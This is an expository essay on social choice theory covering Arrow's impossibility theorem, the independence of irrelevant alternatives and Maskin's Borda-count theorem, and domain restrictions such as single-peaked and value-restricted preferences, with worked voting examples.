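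Mihara (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, argues that small decisive coalitions are less troubling on this reading, because the rule may just be ignoring unlikely states. This defence looks weak to the extent that the rule is meant to stand alone. If there are five experts, we can sort the individuals into five groups, one per expert, and exactly one group is decisive. One expert therefore prevails whenever her preference is the same in every state, even if the other four disagree with her in every state, which makes her a dictator in the ordinary sense on such questions.

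The ignored states can also be likely when taken together. The rule ignores any finite set of states, and if we can list the states and give them ordinary probabilities, some finite set will have a total probability of at least 99.9 percent. Mihara suggests, however, that such a rule might serve as one component of a larger, more appealing rule, which could perhaps deal with these problems.

### Could anyone apply the rule?

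Another, practical objection is that nobody can write down a free ultrafilter of coalitions. Konieczny says that the only ultrafilters anyone can describe explicitly are those built around one person. Proofs that others exist rely on the axiom of choice, which says that one member can be picked from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if no formula specifies which. Eastaugh points out that Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the claim that every infinite set has a free ultrafilter. This claim is weaker than the full axiom of choice, but the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove it without some form of choice. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable rule exists without specifying one that a society could use.

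One response is to consider only coalitions that someone could identify. Mihara therefore considers only those for which a computer program can decide who is a member. He also requires that, for each pair of alternatives, a program can work out the collective preference from a description of who prefers which. One argument for this requirement is that a program gives the same result whoever runs it, which leaves the authorities no room for personal judgment. Mihara proved that any rule meeting this requirement, together with weak Pareto and IIA, has a dictator.

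A construction in Eastaugh helps explain why. It takes any computer program and puts person n in a coalition if the program has stopped by its nth step. Running the program for n steps therefore shows whether person n is a member. If the program ever stops, the coalition includes all but finitely many people, and if it never stops, the coalition is empty. Suppose the members prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. A non-dictatorial rule then ranks A above B exactly when the program stops. If a computer could apply the rule, it could tell whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do this for every program.

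The restriction does remove the need for the axiom of choice, because we can list the identifiable coalitions. Mihara goes through the list in order and admits a coalition as a "majority" if infinitely many people belong to both it and all the coalitions admitted so far. If the even-numbered people come first, they are admitted. The odd-numbered people are then rejected, since they have nobody in common with the even-numbered, but the multiples of three are admitted, because infinitely many of them are even. The admitted coalitions define a specific non-dictatorial rule. The choice is still arbitrary, since the odd-numbered people would have been admitted if they had come first.

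This rule is not computable either, because applying it requires repeatedly checking whether a set is infinite, which no program can do in every case. Mihara shows that the rule becomes computable with an "oracle", an imaginary device that can do exactly this. He left open whether some other non-dictatorial rule could be computed with an oracle that can only determine which programs stop.

Eastaugh measured the difficulty more exactly using reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem requires. Arrow's theorem requires only primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory of finite calculation. Fishburn's theorem, for societies where we can list the people, the coalitions and the profiles, is equivalent to an axiom called arithmetical comprehension. This axiom is far weaker than the axiom of choice, and basic results in calculus also require it, such as the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem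 that every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence. But it implies the existence of sets that no computer can calculate.

There is an exception when the only coalitions allowed are those that include finitely many people or leave out finitely many. These coalitions have just one free ultrafilter, and a computer can apply the resulting rule, which ranks one option above another when all but finitely many people do. But the rule can't rank A and B when the odd-numbered people prefer A and the even-numbered people prefer B, so it avoids dictatorship only by giving up unrestricted domain.

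## Why should the ranking of two alternatives ignore all the others?

IIA is the condition that the Borda count violates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example in which three people rank four alternatives. An alternative gets four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last place.

| Profile | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3 | A | B | C | D |
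|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ABCD | BACD | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Changed | ACDB | BACD | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Only person 1 has changed his ranking, moving B from second place to last. In both profiles, he prefers A to B and the other two prefer B to A. Yet B leads by 11 points to 10 in the original profile, and A leads by 10 to 9 in the changed one. The only difference is where person 1 puts B relative to C and D, which under IIA should not affect how A and B are ranked.

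Whether this counts against the Borda count or against IIA depends partly on what IIA means, because several different conditions share the name.

### Three conditions with one name

Like the modern version of IIA, Arrow's own version compares two profiles, but it concerns society's choices from a menu of available alternatives. Society chooses whatever it ranks highest on the menu. If everyone ranks the items on the menu the same way in both profiles, society must choose the same items in both.

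These two versions are equivalent. Arrow's version covers pairs because every pair of alternatives is a possible menu. Conversely, the best items on any menu depend only on how society ranks each pair of them. Arrow wrote of "a given environment", which could mean one particular menu, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem requires the condition to hold for every menu.

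The third condition involves only one profile. If society chooses x from a large menu and some other alternatives then become unavailable, it should still choose x. A rule that ranks all the alternatives once and keeps to that ranking always meets this condition, because removing other alternatives leaves x ranked highest among those that remain.

The Borda count can pass or fail this test, depending on whether we recount the points after alternatives drop out. A wins in the changed profile. If C and D drop out and we keep the original totals, A still wins by 10 to 9, so the choice is consistent even though the rule violates IIA. If we recount with only A and B on the ballot, B wins by 5 to 4. The recount ignores the alternatives that dropped out, but the winner changes when the menu shrinks. A rule can therefore ignore unavailable alternatives without choosing consistently, or the reverse.

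Arrow blurred this distinction when he tried to justify his condition. He imagined an election in which a candidate dies after the vote, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. But in this story only the menu changes, not anyone's preferences. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The example seems to fit the shrinking menu much better than the comparison of two profiles, though Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman took the contrary view in 1991.

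One way to rescue the example is to treat the death as a change in the ballots. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, treats a candidate who does not run as ranked last by everybody. If we move C and D to the bottom of every ranking in the changed profile, person 1's ACDB becomes ABCD. This restores the original profile, and B overtakes A. IIA would then require the survivors to keep their order, but only because of an assumption that is not in Arrow's story.

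### What the condition leaves open

Some statements of IIA are too strong. Under one of them, if each person ranks x at least as high as y in two profiles, the group must do so in both or in neither. Suppose everyone is indifferent between a reform and the status quo in one profile and strictly prefers the reform in another. Everyone ranks the reform at least as high as the status quo in both, so this version forbids a rule that keeps the status quo unless people think the reform is an improvement. Arrow's condition permits such a rule, because indifference and strict preference are different ways of ranking the pair.

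IIA also allows a rule to consider things other than preferences. Suppose we consider taking some of Peter's money and giving it to Paul, first in a case where Peter is rich and Paul is poor, then in a case where their positions are reversed. Paul favours the transfer in both cases, and Peter opposes it. IIA still allows a rule to approve the transfer to a poor Paul and reject the transfer to a rich one, because these are different pairs of alternatives. A stronger condition, strong neutrality, forbids this by requiring society to treat any two pairs alike if people's preferences over them follow the same pattern.

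But Arrow's other conditions remove this freedom. If Peter and Paul are the whole society and the rule approves even one transfer that Peter opposes, Paul has prevailed against everyone else on one pair of alternatives. The proof of the theorem then shows that he is the dictator on every pair.

### Four defences

In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow defended IIA by arguing that we can ideally observe people's preferences among the available alternatives, but not among infeasible ones. Hansson objected that this argument concerns only the set of alternatives that happens to be available, while IIA applies to every set, including each pair of candidates on the same ballot.

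Gerry Mackie made a similar point with the American presidential election of 2000. Whether voters preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush should not depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But IIA also requires that it not depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was a candidate. Their preferences about Nader were as observable as any others, and he was not irrelevant in the ordinary sense. Mackie thinks that IIA is appealing partly because people confuse the ordinary meaning of "irrelevant" with the one IIA uses.

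IIA can also save effort, since it lets us compare two policies by asking each person a single question. This saving mostly disappears if we want a complete ranking, because asking about every pair gives us each person's whole ranking anyway. I think a related problem is more serious for the Borda count. Somebody has to decide which alternatives are on the list, and that choice can change how A and B rank. In the changed profile, A beats B when the list has four alternatives. If we remove D and recount, A and B tie with seven points each. If we remove C as well, B wins.

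The reason that Maskin finds most compelling is protection against spoilers. His example borrows its names from the 2016 Republican primaries:

- 40 percent of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third.
- 25 percent rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump third.
- 35 percent rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third.

Under plurality rule, which counts only first places, Trump wins with 40 percent, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. Suppose Rubio's supporters instead rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third. Almost any reasonable rule would then put Kasich above Trump. Since nobody has changed how they rank those two, a rule that satisfies IIA must also put Kasich above Trump in the original case.

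Maskin argues, however, that IIA is stronger than this purpose requires. Suppose 45 percent of voters rank the alternatives xzy and 55 percent rank them yxz. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, x beats y by 245 points to 210 for every hundred voters. If the 45 percent move z to the bottom, y beats x by 255 to 245. This violates IIA, but z did not split the first-place votes, because nobody ranked it first. Maskin instead treats z's position as evidence that voters who put z between x and y probably care more about the difference between x and y than voters who put the two next to each other.

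This reply relies on a narrow definition of a spoiler, as a candidate who changes the result by moving from the bottom of everyone's ranking to the top of some voters' rankings. Maskin himself treats a candidate whom everyone ranks last as one who does not run. So y wins if z stays out and x wins if z runs, although 55 percent of voters prefer y to x in both cases. Supporters of y could reasonably call z a spoiler, unless they accept that z's position in the rankings reveals how strongly the other voters feel.

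The last defence of IIA, made by Iain McLean, is that voting rules without it are very open to manipulation by misreporting. If the original profile in the four-candidate example is sincere, person 1 can make A win by pretending that B is his last choice. Borda is said to have replied to such criticism that he meant his method for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had proposed the same method centuries earlier, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

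The problem gets worse if the others retaliate. If persons 2 and 3 put A last, the ballots are ACDB, BCDA and BCDA, and C ties with B for first place with nine points, although everyone really prefers both A and B to C. But insisting on IIA does not give us a usable rule, because the only rules that satisfy it along with the other conditions are dictatorships. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s implies that any non-dictatorial rule for choosing a single winner from three or more possible winners sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences.

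### Envy

In an example from Mark Fleurbaey, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, IIA excludes information about fairness. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. We must decide whether to transfer one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Both always want more fruit, so Ann favours the transfer and Bob opposes it.

Suppose both of them find the two current baskets equally good. Neither envies the other now, but after the transfer both would agree that Bob had the worse basket. With different tastes, they might agree that Ann has the worse basket now, and find the baskets equally good after the transfer. A rule designed to avoid envy should therefore reject the transfer in the first case and approve it in the second. IIA does not allow this, because Ann's and Bob's preferences about the transfer itself are the same in both cases. Whether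 Ann envies Bob depends on whether she would like to swap baskets with him, and the swap is a third alternative.

### IIA without the Pareto condition

IIA is also very restrictive when combined with only unrestricted domain and social ordering. In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, Holliday and Kelley (2022) state a result that goes back to Yasusuke Murakami in 1968 and Robert Wilson in 1972. It replaces weak Pareto with the much weaker requirement that, for any alternatives x and y, society ranks x strictly above y in at least one profile. With three or more alternatives, the rule must then have either a dictator or an inverse dictator, someone whose every strict preference society reverses.

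If we drop this requirement too, Wilson showed that the remaining rules are essentially the family that Mossel later used in his quantitative theorem. In these rules, the relations between blocks of alternatives are fixed, and each block has a dictator or an inverse dictator. For example, a rule could rank every policy that a religious code permits above every policy it forbids, copy one person's ranking of the permitted policies, and reverse another person's ranking of the forbidden ones. Giving up weak Pareto therefore doesn't give us more democratic rules, and we have to look at weaker versions of IIA.

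### Two small relaxations

If each voter ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, weak IIA only prohibits society from ranking x strictly above y in one and strictly below y in the other. Society may still rank x above y in one profile and equal to y in the other. The Borda count violates even weak IIA, since it ranks B strictly ahead of A in the original profile and strictly behind A in the changed one.

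Weak IIA does not help much. Nick Baigent proved in 1987 that, with at least four alternatives, any rule that satisfies it together with unrestricted domain, social ordering and weak Pareto has a weak dictator. If this person strictly prefers x to y, society can declare a tie but never ranks y strictly above x.

With three alternatives, there are rules without a weak dictator, at least if the number of people is odd and at least three, and nobody's ranking has ties. One such rule follows every unanimous preference and otherwise declares ties wherever it can. The difficulty arises when people agree only that A is better than B, because C cannot then tie with both. In that case, the rule ranks C level with A if a majority prefers C to B, and level with B otherwise. Every strict collective preference then has a majority behind it, so the same votes on a pair never lead to opposite results, and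 nobody has a veto.

Holliday and Kelley propose a condition between IIA and weak IIA that avoids these impossibility results if we also relax the requirement of a full social ranking.

Fleurbaey recommends a different relaxation, weak independence, which he credits to Hansson and Elisha Pazner. The collective ranking of x and y may depend on how people rank x against y and on which other alternatives each person finds exactly as good as x or as y. A rule can then use the fact that Ann is indifferent between her basket and Bob's. Fleurbaey discusses rules that satisfy weak independence and the rest of Arrow's conditions. The approach suits problems like dividing fruit, where people are indifferent between many baskets. It adds nothing in an election where no voter ranks two candidates equally, because weak independence then reduces to IIA.

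### Maskin's theorem

Maskin allows the rule to use the number of alternatives that each person places between x and y. His modified IIA requires the collective ranking of x and y to be the same in two profiles only when each individual "ranks the two alternatives the same way in both profiles" and "ranks the same number of other alternatives between the two alternatives in both profiles". In the four-candidate example, person 1 places no alternatives between A and B in the original profile but two in the changed one, so modified IIA allows the collective ranking of A and B to change.

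The argument for using this information assumes that an outside observer has no reason to expect any of x, y and z to have a higher utility than the others. If a voter ranks z between x and y, the gap between their utilities is the whole distance from the voter's highest utility to the lowest. If z is above or below both, the gap is only part of that distance. So the expected gap is larger when z is in the middle. Maskin says this is the only inference of its kind we can make without knowing more about the utilities. For instance, we cannot tell whether the expected gap is larger when z is above both or below both.

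An individual voter can still rank z in the middle and barely care about any of the three. The assumption that the alternatives are interchangeable is most plausible if, as Maskin imagines, society adopts the rule long before it knows what the alternatives will be. It seems less plausible if a party can nominate extra candidates to fill the gap between its own candidate and a rival.

Modified IIA does not single out a rule by itself. Maskin keeps unrestricted domain and social ordering, and adds five conditions. Three of them extend May's conditions for majority rule to more than two alternatives: anonymity (May's egalitarian condition), neutrality, which now covers any relabelling of the alternatives, and positive responsiveness. The other two are:

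- Ranking consistency: if several separate groups produce the same collective ranking without ties, its top alternative also comes first when the groups vote together.
- Continuity: if x ranks at least as high as y in a series of profiles that get closer and closer to some final profile, it also does so in the final profile.

The theorem is that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all of these conditions. It assumes a continuum of voters, so that only the share of voters with each ranking matters, and that no voter ranks two alternatives equally. Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship follow from the other conditions.

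The proof's main idea is easiest to see when voters can have only Condorcet's three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose a third of the voters have each ranking. If the rule ranked A above B, relabelling the alternatives would show that it also ranks B above C and C above A, which is a cycle. It can't rank B above A for the same reason, so A and B must tie.

Voters with ABC or CAB prefer A to B and rank nothing between them. Voters with BCA prefer B to A and rank C between them. Modified IIA therefore requires A and B to tie whenever exactly two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, regardless of how those voters divide between ABC and CAB. Positive responsiveness then requires A to win if its share is above two-thirds and lose if it is below. This is the Borda count, under which A gains one point on B from each voter who prefers A and loses two from each voter who prefers B. A can therefore lose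 to B even when 60 percent of voters prefer A.

On these three rankings, a voter cannot change the number of alternatives between A and B without changing which of the two ranks higher, so modified IIA and Arrow's IIA are equivalent here, and the Borda count satisfies both. To cover all other rankings, Maskin takes profiles in which the Borda count gives a tie, splits them into symmetrical pieces like this one, and uses ranking consistency and continuity to recombine the pieces.

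That last step requires ranking consistency. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other rules for three alternatives that satisfy modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and Pareto. One of them, which Maskin gives as a formula, divides the voters into a camp with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB and a camp with the reverse cycle, ACB, CBA and BAC. It multiplies each alternative's Borda points from each camp by the sum of six and the camp's share of the electorate, then adds the two results.

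Suppose that out of every twelve voters, five rank the alternatives BCA, two ABC, two CAB and three ACB. Under the ordinary Borda count, A and B tie with 24 points each. The nine voters with BCA, ABC or CAB form one camp, which puts B ahead by six points, and the three with ACB form the other, which puts A ahead by six. Gendler's rule multiplies the larger camp's points by 6.75 and the smaller camp's by 6.25, so B wins. The rule violates ranking consistency because the camps' shares, and therefore their weights, can change when groups of voters merge.

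Maskin left open whether his theorem also holds for a finite number of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, found that it does if we replace continuity with a condition that the rule not be overly sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences. Other ways of weakening IIA can favour other rules. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, combined one weakened version, Coherent IIA, with five widely satisfied conditions and arrived at Split Cycle.

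The Borda count also compares preferences between voters, although none of Maskin's conditions mentions such comparisons. One voter who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels out two voters who rank y one place above x. Modified IIA only gives a reason to think that a larger gap in one voter's ranking indicates a stronger preference on that voter's part. How much a gap in one voter's ranking counts against a gap in another's follows from the conditions taken together, including the requirement to treat all voters alike.

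## Can similarity between people's preferences prevent the conflict?

If we give up unrestricted domain and consider only people whose preferences are similar in the right way, profiles like Condorcet's never arise, and majority rule can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. It can be enough that everyone sees the alternatives as lying in the same order, for example from low to high or from left to right, even if they disagree about which one is best.

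### Single-peaked preferences

The economist Duncan Black described the best-known case in 1948. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line. A person's preferences are single-peaked on that line if, of any two alternatives on the same side of her favourite, she prefers the nearer one. Here five people choose among five tax rates:

| Person | Ranking of tax rates (percent, best first) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
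| 2 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 10 |
| 3 | 30, 20, 10, 40, 50 |
| 4 | 40, 30, 20, 10, 50 |
| 5 | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

All five have single-peaked preferences. Person 2 likes 20 percent best and would rather pay 50 than 10, which the definition allows because 10 and 50 are on opposite sides of 20. It would not allow her to rank 50 above 30. An equivalent definition is that, of any three alternatives, nobody ranks last the one that lies between the other two on the line.

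Black proved that if the number of people is odd, majority rule gives an ordering, and the median person's favourite is at the top. When people are lined up by their favourites, the median person has equally many people on each side. Here that is person 3, who wants 30 percent. 30 beats any lower rate because person 3 and everyone who wants more than 30 support it, and together they are a majority. It beats any higher rate because person 3 and everyone who wants less than 30 support it, and they are also a majority.

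If 30 is removed, the preferences are still single-peaked, so the new median favourite beats every other remaining rate. The favourites are now 10, 20, 20, 40 and 50, which puts 20 second. Without 20, they are 10, 40, 10, 40 and 50, whose median is 40, so 40 comes third. Finally, 10 beats 50 by three votes to two. The collective ranking is 30, 20, 40, 10, 50, and it can't contain a cycle because each rate beats all those below it.

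Nobody in the table has this ranking, because different people are in the median position at different stages, but it is still single-peaked. Elkind, Lackner and Peters prove in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) that the ranking is always single-peaked when the number of people is odd.

Majority rule always satisfies weak Pareto and IIA, so on this domain it meets every condition except unrestricted domain. It satisfies non-dictatorship as long as the domain allows preferences to vary enough that each person is sometimes outvoted.

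Choosing the median favourite also avoids the manipulation that can arise with unrestricted preferences under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Person 5 would like a rate above 30, but his favourite is already above the median, so claiming to want more would not raise it. Claiming to want less could only lower the median or leave it unchanged.

### Even numbers and phantom voters

Black's result can fail when the number of people is even. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people, who rank the alternatives CAB and BCA. Both rankings are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. A ties with B, and B ties with C, so transitivity would require A to rank at least as high as C. But both people prefer C to A.

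We can repair this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking that is single-peaked on the same line. If the phantom's ranking is CBA, then C beats B, B beats A and C beats A. Weak Pareto still holds because one phantom can't outvote two people who agree. IIA holds because the phantom's ranking never changes, so only real people's votes can change the result. However, somebody has to choose the phantom's ranking in advance, and it settles every tie between a given pair in favour of the same alternative.

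Hervé Moulin introduced phantom voters in 1980 for a different problem, finding which rules for choosing a single winner never reward lying. He considered n people with single-peaked preferences on a fixed line, and rules that treat everyone equally and never choose an alternative if another is better for some people and worse for none. Among these rules, the ones that never reward lying are exactly those that choose the median of the n reported favourites and n − 1 phantom favourites fixed in advance.

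With five taxpayers there are four phantoms. If two are at 10 percent and two at 50, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. If all four are at 10 percent, the result is the lowest favourite anyone reports. If all four are at 40, the rate is 40 unless all five people want less or all five want more, much as if 40 percent were the status quo and changing it required unanimity.

### Single-crossing preferences

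Single-peakedness relies on an ordering of the alternatives, but we can also order the people. Preferences are single-crossing if we can line people up so that, for every pair of alternatives, everyone who prefers the first is on one side and everyone who prefers the second is on the other.

Income taxes are a common example in economics. If one voter prefers a high tax rate to a low one because of the benefits it pays for, voters with lower incomes will plausibly prefer it too.

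With an odd number of people, the median person's whole ranking becomes the collective ranking. Suppose the median person prefers A to B. Opinion on this pair changes at most once along the line, so everyone on at least one side of her also prefers A to B, and together with her they form a majority. The same reasoning works for every pair.

For example, the rankings ABC, CAB and CBA are single-crossing in that order, and majority rule gives CAB, the ranking of the person in the middle. These rankings are not single-peaked on any line, because each of the three alternatives comes last in one of them. The preferences in the tax example are single-peaked but cannot be single-crossing, because the collective ranking there belongs to nobody.

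If the order of the people is fixed in advance, for instance by income, the same person is the median at every profile. She then counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense, like Zelig on his committee, even though she has no special power.

### Value restriction

Amartya Sen proposed a more general condition in 1966. Preferences are value-restricted if every set of three alternatives contains one that nobody ranks best of the three, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks worst.

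Single-peaked preferences satisfy this because nobody ranks the middle alternative on the line worst. If homes and the possible sites for a polluting factory lie along one road, and people want the factory as far from their homes as possible, nobody ranks the middle site best. If people choosing among two Italian restaurants and a Thai one care most about cuisine, nobody ranks the Thai restaurant in the middle.

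To see why value restriction blocks cycles, suppose nobody's ranking has ties and that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities have at least one member in common. So somebody prefers A to B and B to C, and must have the ranking ABC. By the same argument, somebody has BCA and somebody has CAB. Each alternative then comes first in one of these rankings, second in another and last in the third, which value restriction forbids.

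Suppose an odd number of people, whose rankings have no ties, may each hold any ranking on a list of permitted rankings. Value restriction of the list is then also necessary to rule out majority cycles. A list that is not value-restricted contains three rankings that form Condorcet's profile on some three alternatives. With five people, majority rule cycles if two hold ABC, two hold BCA and one holds CAB. This result concerns the whole list, and a particular profile may fail value restriction without producing a cycle. For example, if one person holds ABC, one holds BCA and three hold CAB, the collective ranking is CAB.

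Ties and even numbers of people require a different condition, which Ken-Ichi Inada found in 1969, as did Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik. Sen and Pattanaik's version, extremal restriction, says that if anyone ranks three alternatives x, y, z in that order without ties, then everyone who prefers z to x must rank them z, y, x. Every set of three alternatives satisfies this condition if and only if majority rule gives an ordering for any number of people, however the permitted rankings are distributed among them. The two-person example violates the condition because one person has CAB, so anyone who prefers B to C would have to rank the alternatives BAC, but the other person has BCA.

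Inada's version lists the ways in which a set of three alternatives can satisfy the condition:

- Everybody is indifferent between at least two of the three.
- Whenever somebody ranks them x, y, z without ties, nobody prefers z to x.
- Whenever somebody ranks them x, y, z without ties, everyone else has the same ranking, has its reverse, or is indifferent between x and z.

Sen and Pattanaik also asked when every menu contains an alternative that no majority wants to replace, which is a weaker demand than an ordering. Each set of three alternatives must then satisfy value restriction, extremal restriction or limited agreement. Limited agreement means that the set contains two alternatives, x and y, such that everyone ranks x at least as high as y. Value restriction here ignores anyone who is indifferent among all three.

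### How much do these conditions exclude?

Five alternatives have 120 strict rankings, but only 16 of them are single-peaked on a given line. We can count these by filling in a ranking from the bottom. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on. That gives two options at each of four steps, and the remaining alternative takes first place. With m alternatives, there are 2 to the power m − 1 single-peaked rankings. If five people each picked a strict ranking at random, the chance that all five rankings would be single-peaked on a given line would be about 1 in 24,000.

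Other lists of rankings can be larger and still never produce a cycle for an odd number of people:

| Alternatives | All strict rankings | Largest cycle-free list | Single-peaked on a given line | Most rankings in a single-crossing profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 | 16 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 100 | 64 | 22 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 224 | 128 | 29 |

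Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, recount how researchers long underestimated how large a cycle-free list of rankings can be. In 1978 R. C. Johnson conjectured that no such list is larger than the single-peaked one. A 1984 paper refuted this, but John Craven, unaware of it, made the same conjecture in 1992. Although larger cycle-free lists exist, Zhou and Markström (2025) note in *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* that none of them contains the single-peaked list, so adding even one ranking to it makes a cycle possible.

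Nobody knows the exact maximum for nine or more alternatives. Karpov and colleagues noticed that the largest known lists usually contain very large lists for one alternative fewer, so they built new lists by joining two overlapping smaller ones. Using a computer search, they found a list of 492 rankings for nine alternatives, up from the previous record of 488, and one of 3,155,366 for twenty. They also proved that the maximum eventually grows by a factor of at least about 2.198 per alternative.

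This is still a tiny share of all rankings. Going from nineteen alternatives to twenty multiplies the number of possible rankings by twenty, and the largest known list for twenty alternatives contains only about one ranking in 770 billion. The large lists also restrict people in odd ways. In the largest list for eight alternatives, only four can be anyone's favourite, whereas on a line every alternative can be somebody's favourite.

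A single person can also destroy single-peakedness, however large the electorate is. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) gives an example in which many people rank four alternatives ABCD and many others rank them DCBA. These preferences are single-peaked only on the line A, B, C, D or its reverse. If one person with the ranking ABDC joins, the electorate's preferences are no longer single-peaked on any line. But the three rankings are still value-restricted, so majority rule still can't cycle if the number of people is odd.

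### More than one dimension

Whether single-peaked preferences prevent the conflict depends on how the alternatives are arranged. Times of day, for instance, lie on a circle. If each person can cut the circle at a different point and have single-peaked preferences on the resulting line, Condorcet's profile is possible. Elkind and colleagues report that on a circle majorities can form any pattern.

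Dividing a sum of money among selfish people is worse still, because a cycle is certain. Suppose three people divide 60 euros, and each cares only about his own share:

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Any other division can also be defeated, because someone must receive money under it, and the other two can always propose to split that person's share between themselves.

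Voting in two dimensions has a similar problem. Suppose three people have to decide where to dig a well, and each wants it as close to home as possible. Person 1 lives at a crossroads, person 2 lives 10 kilometres east of it, and person 3 lives 10 kilometres north of it. If the proposed site is not on the straight line between two of the homes, moving it to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both. No site is on all three lines, so whatever site is proposed, two of the three people prefer another.

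Repeated votes can take the well a long way:

| Site (km east, km north) | Who votes to move there | Distance from persons 1, 2 and 3 (km) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | starting point | 4.2, 7.6, 7.6 |
| (6, 6) | 2 and 3 | 8.5, 7.2, 7.2 |
| (6, −5) | 1 and 2 | 7.8, 6.4, 16.2 |
| (14, 3) | 2 and 3 | 14.3, 5.0, 15.7 |
| (−13, 3) | 1 and 3 | 13.3, 23.2, 14.8 |

Each move brings the well closer to two of the three people, yet after four moves it is farther from everyone than at the start.

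Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a site can remain unbeaten only in special circumstances. If the number of people is odd, preferences are smooth and the site is exactly one person's ideal, the others must be divisible into pairs whose members want to move in exactly opposite directions. For example, if one person lives at the crossroads and four others live 10 kilometres to the north, south, east and west, the crossroads beats every other site. But if the eastern neighbour's home is slightly farther north, the northern, eastern and western neighbours, who form a majority, all gain from a small move north and very slightly west.

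Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when no such balanced site exists, and people want the outcome to be as close as possible to their ideal points in two or more dimensions, some sequence of majority votes leads from any point to any other. Someone who controls the order of the votes could therefore get any outcome he wants if he knows everyone's preferences and people vote sincerely at each step. The theorem doesn't show that an actual committee would follow such a sequence.

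### Economic domains

Majority rule fails in these examples, but another rule might still succeed. When selfish people divide a fixed sum, ranking the divisions by the size of the smallest share does succeed. This rule gives an ordering and has no dictator. Weak Pareto never applies, because one division can't give everybody more than another. IIA is satisfied because we know everyone's preferences in advance, so the domain contains only one profile and there is no second profile to compare it with.

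This way around the theorem fails when people's tastes can vary. Suppose a town can have one park and six clinics, three of each, or six parks and one clinic. Everybody wants more of both, and nobody minds a balanced mixture. These standard economic assumptions still allow people to rank the three options in any of the six possible orders. Someone who sees a park and a clinic as roughly equal substitutes ranks three of each last, because it provides six facilities instead of seven. Someone who thinks each is of little use without the other ranks it first.

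In 1979 Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved that the impossibility returns for two or more public goods under such assumptions. The proof of Arrow's theorem needs only three alternatives that people can rank in any way, so each set like the one above has a dictator. Two of these sets that share a pair of alternatives must have the same dictator, because two dictators who disagreed about that pair couldn't both prevail. Chains of overlapping sets connect all the pairs on which people could disagree, so one person dictates on all of them. On the remaining pairs, everyone prefers the same option because it has at least as much of every good and more of some.

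The argument also applies to the well. Depending on where they live, people can rank any three sites that are not on one line in all six orders, and these sets of three overlap across the whole map. So even if we exclude a huge number of preferences, there may still be no rule that meets Arrow's other conditions. That depends on whether the remaining preferences include enough connected sets of three that people can rank in any order.

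### How close do real preferences come?

Real preferences rarely fit a single line exactly. *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020) examined 25 suitable files from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, including rankings of university courses, T-shirt designs and sushi. None was single-peaked on any line. There is no obvious line along which to arrange types of sushi or an AI model's possible answers to a question. Preferences over tax rates or party positions might fit better. An exact fit is also a very strict test, since one unusual person is enough to fail it.

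A 2013 study by Sui and colleagues used a looser test with two lines. A voter passes if she never ranks an alternative below one that is farther from her favourite in the same direction on both lines. According to Elkind and colleagues, the best pair of lines fitted 47 to 65 percent of voters in real election data. They warn that this test may be less demanding than it sounds, because two suitably chosen lines can accommodate every ranking of four alternatives, and three lines can accommodate every ranking of sixteen. A cycle can therefore occur even if every voter passes the two-line test.

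Cycles nevertheless seem to be uncommon. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) describes 7,582 "elections" gathered from sources such as sports results, music charts and university rankings. In experiments on samples from this collection, most elections had a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other by majority vote. But the voters in these data are not people stating preferences. In the tennis data, for example, each weekly ranking of the players counts as one voter. An election with a Condorcet winner can also still have a cycle among the other alternatives.

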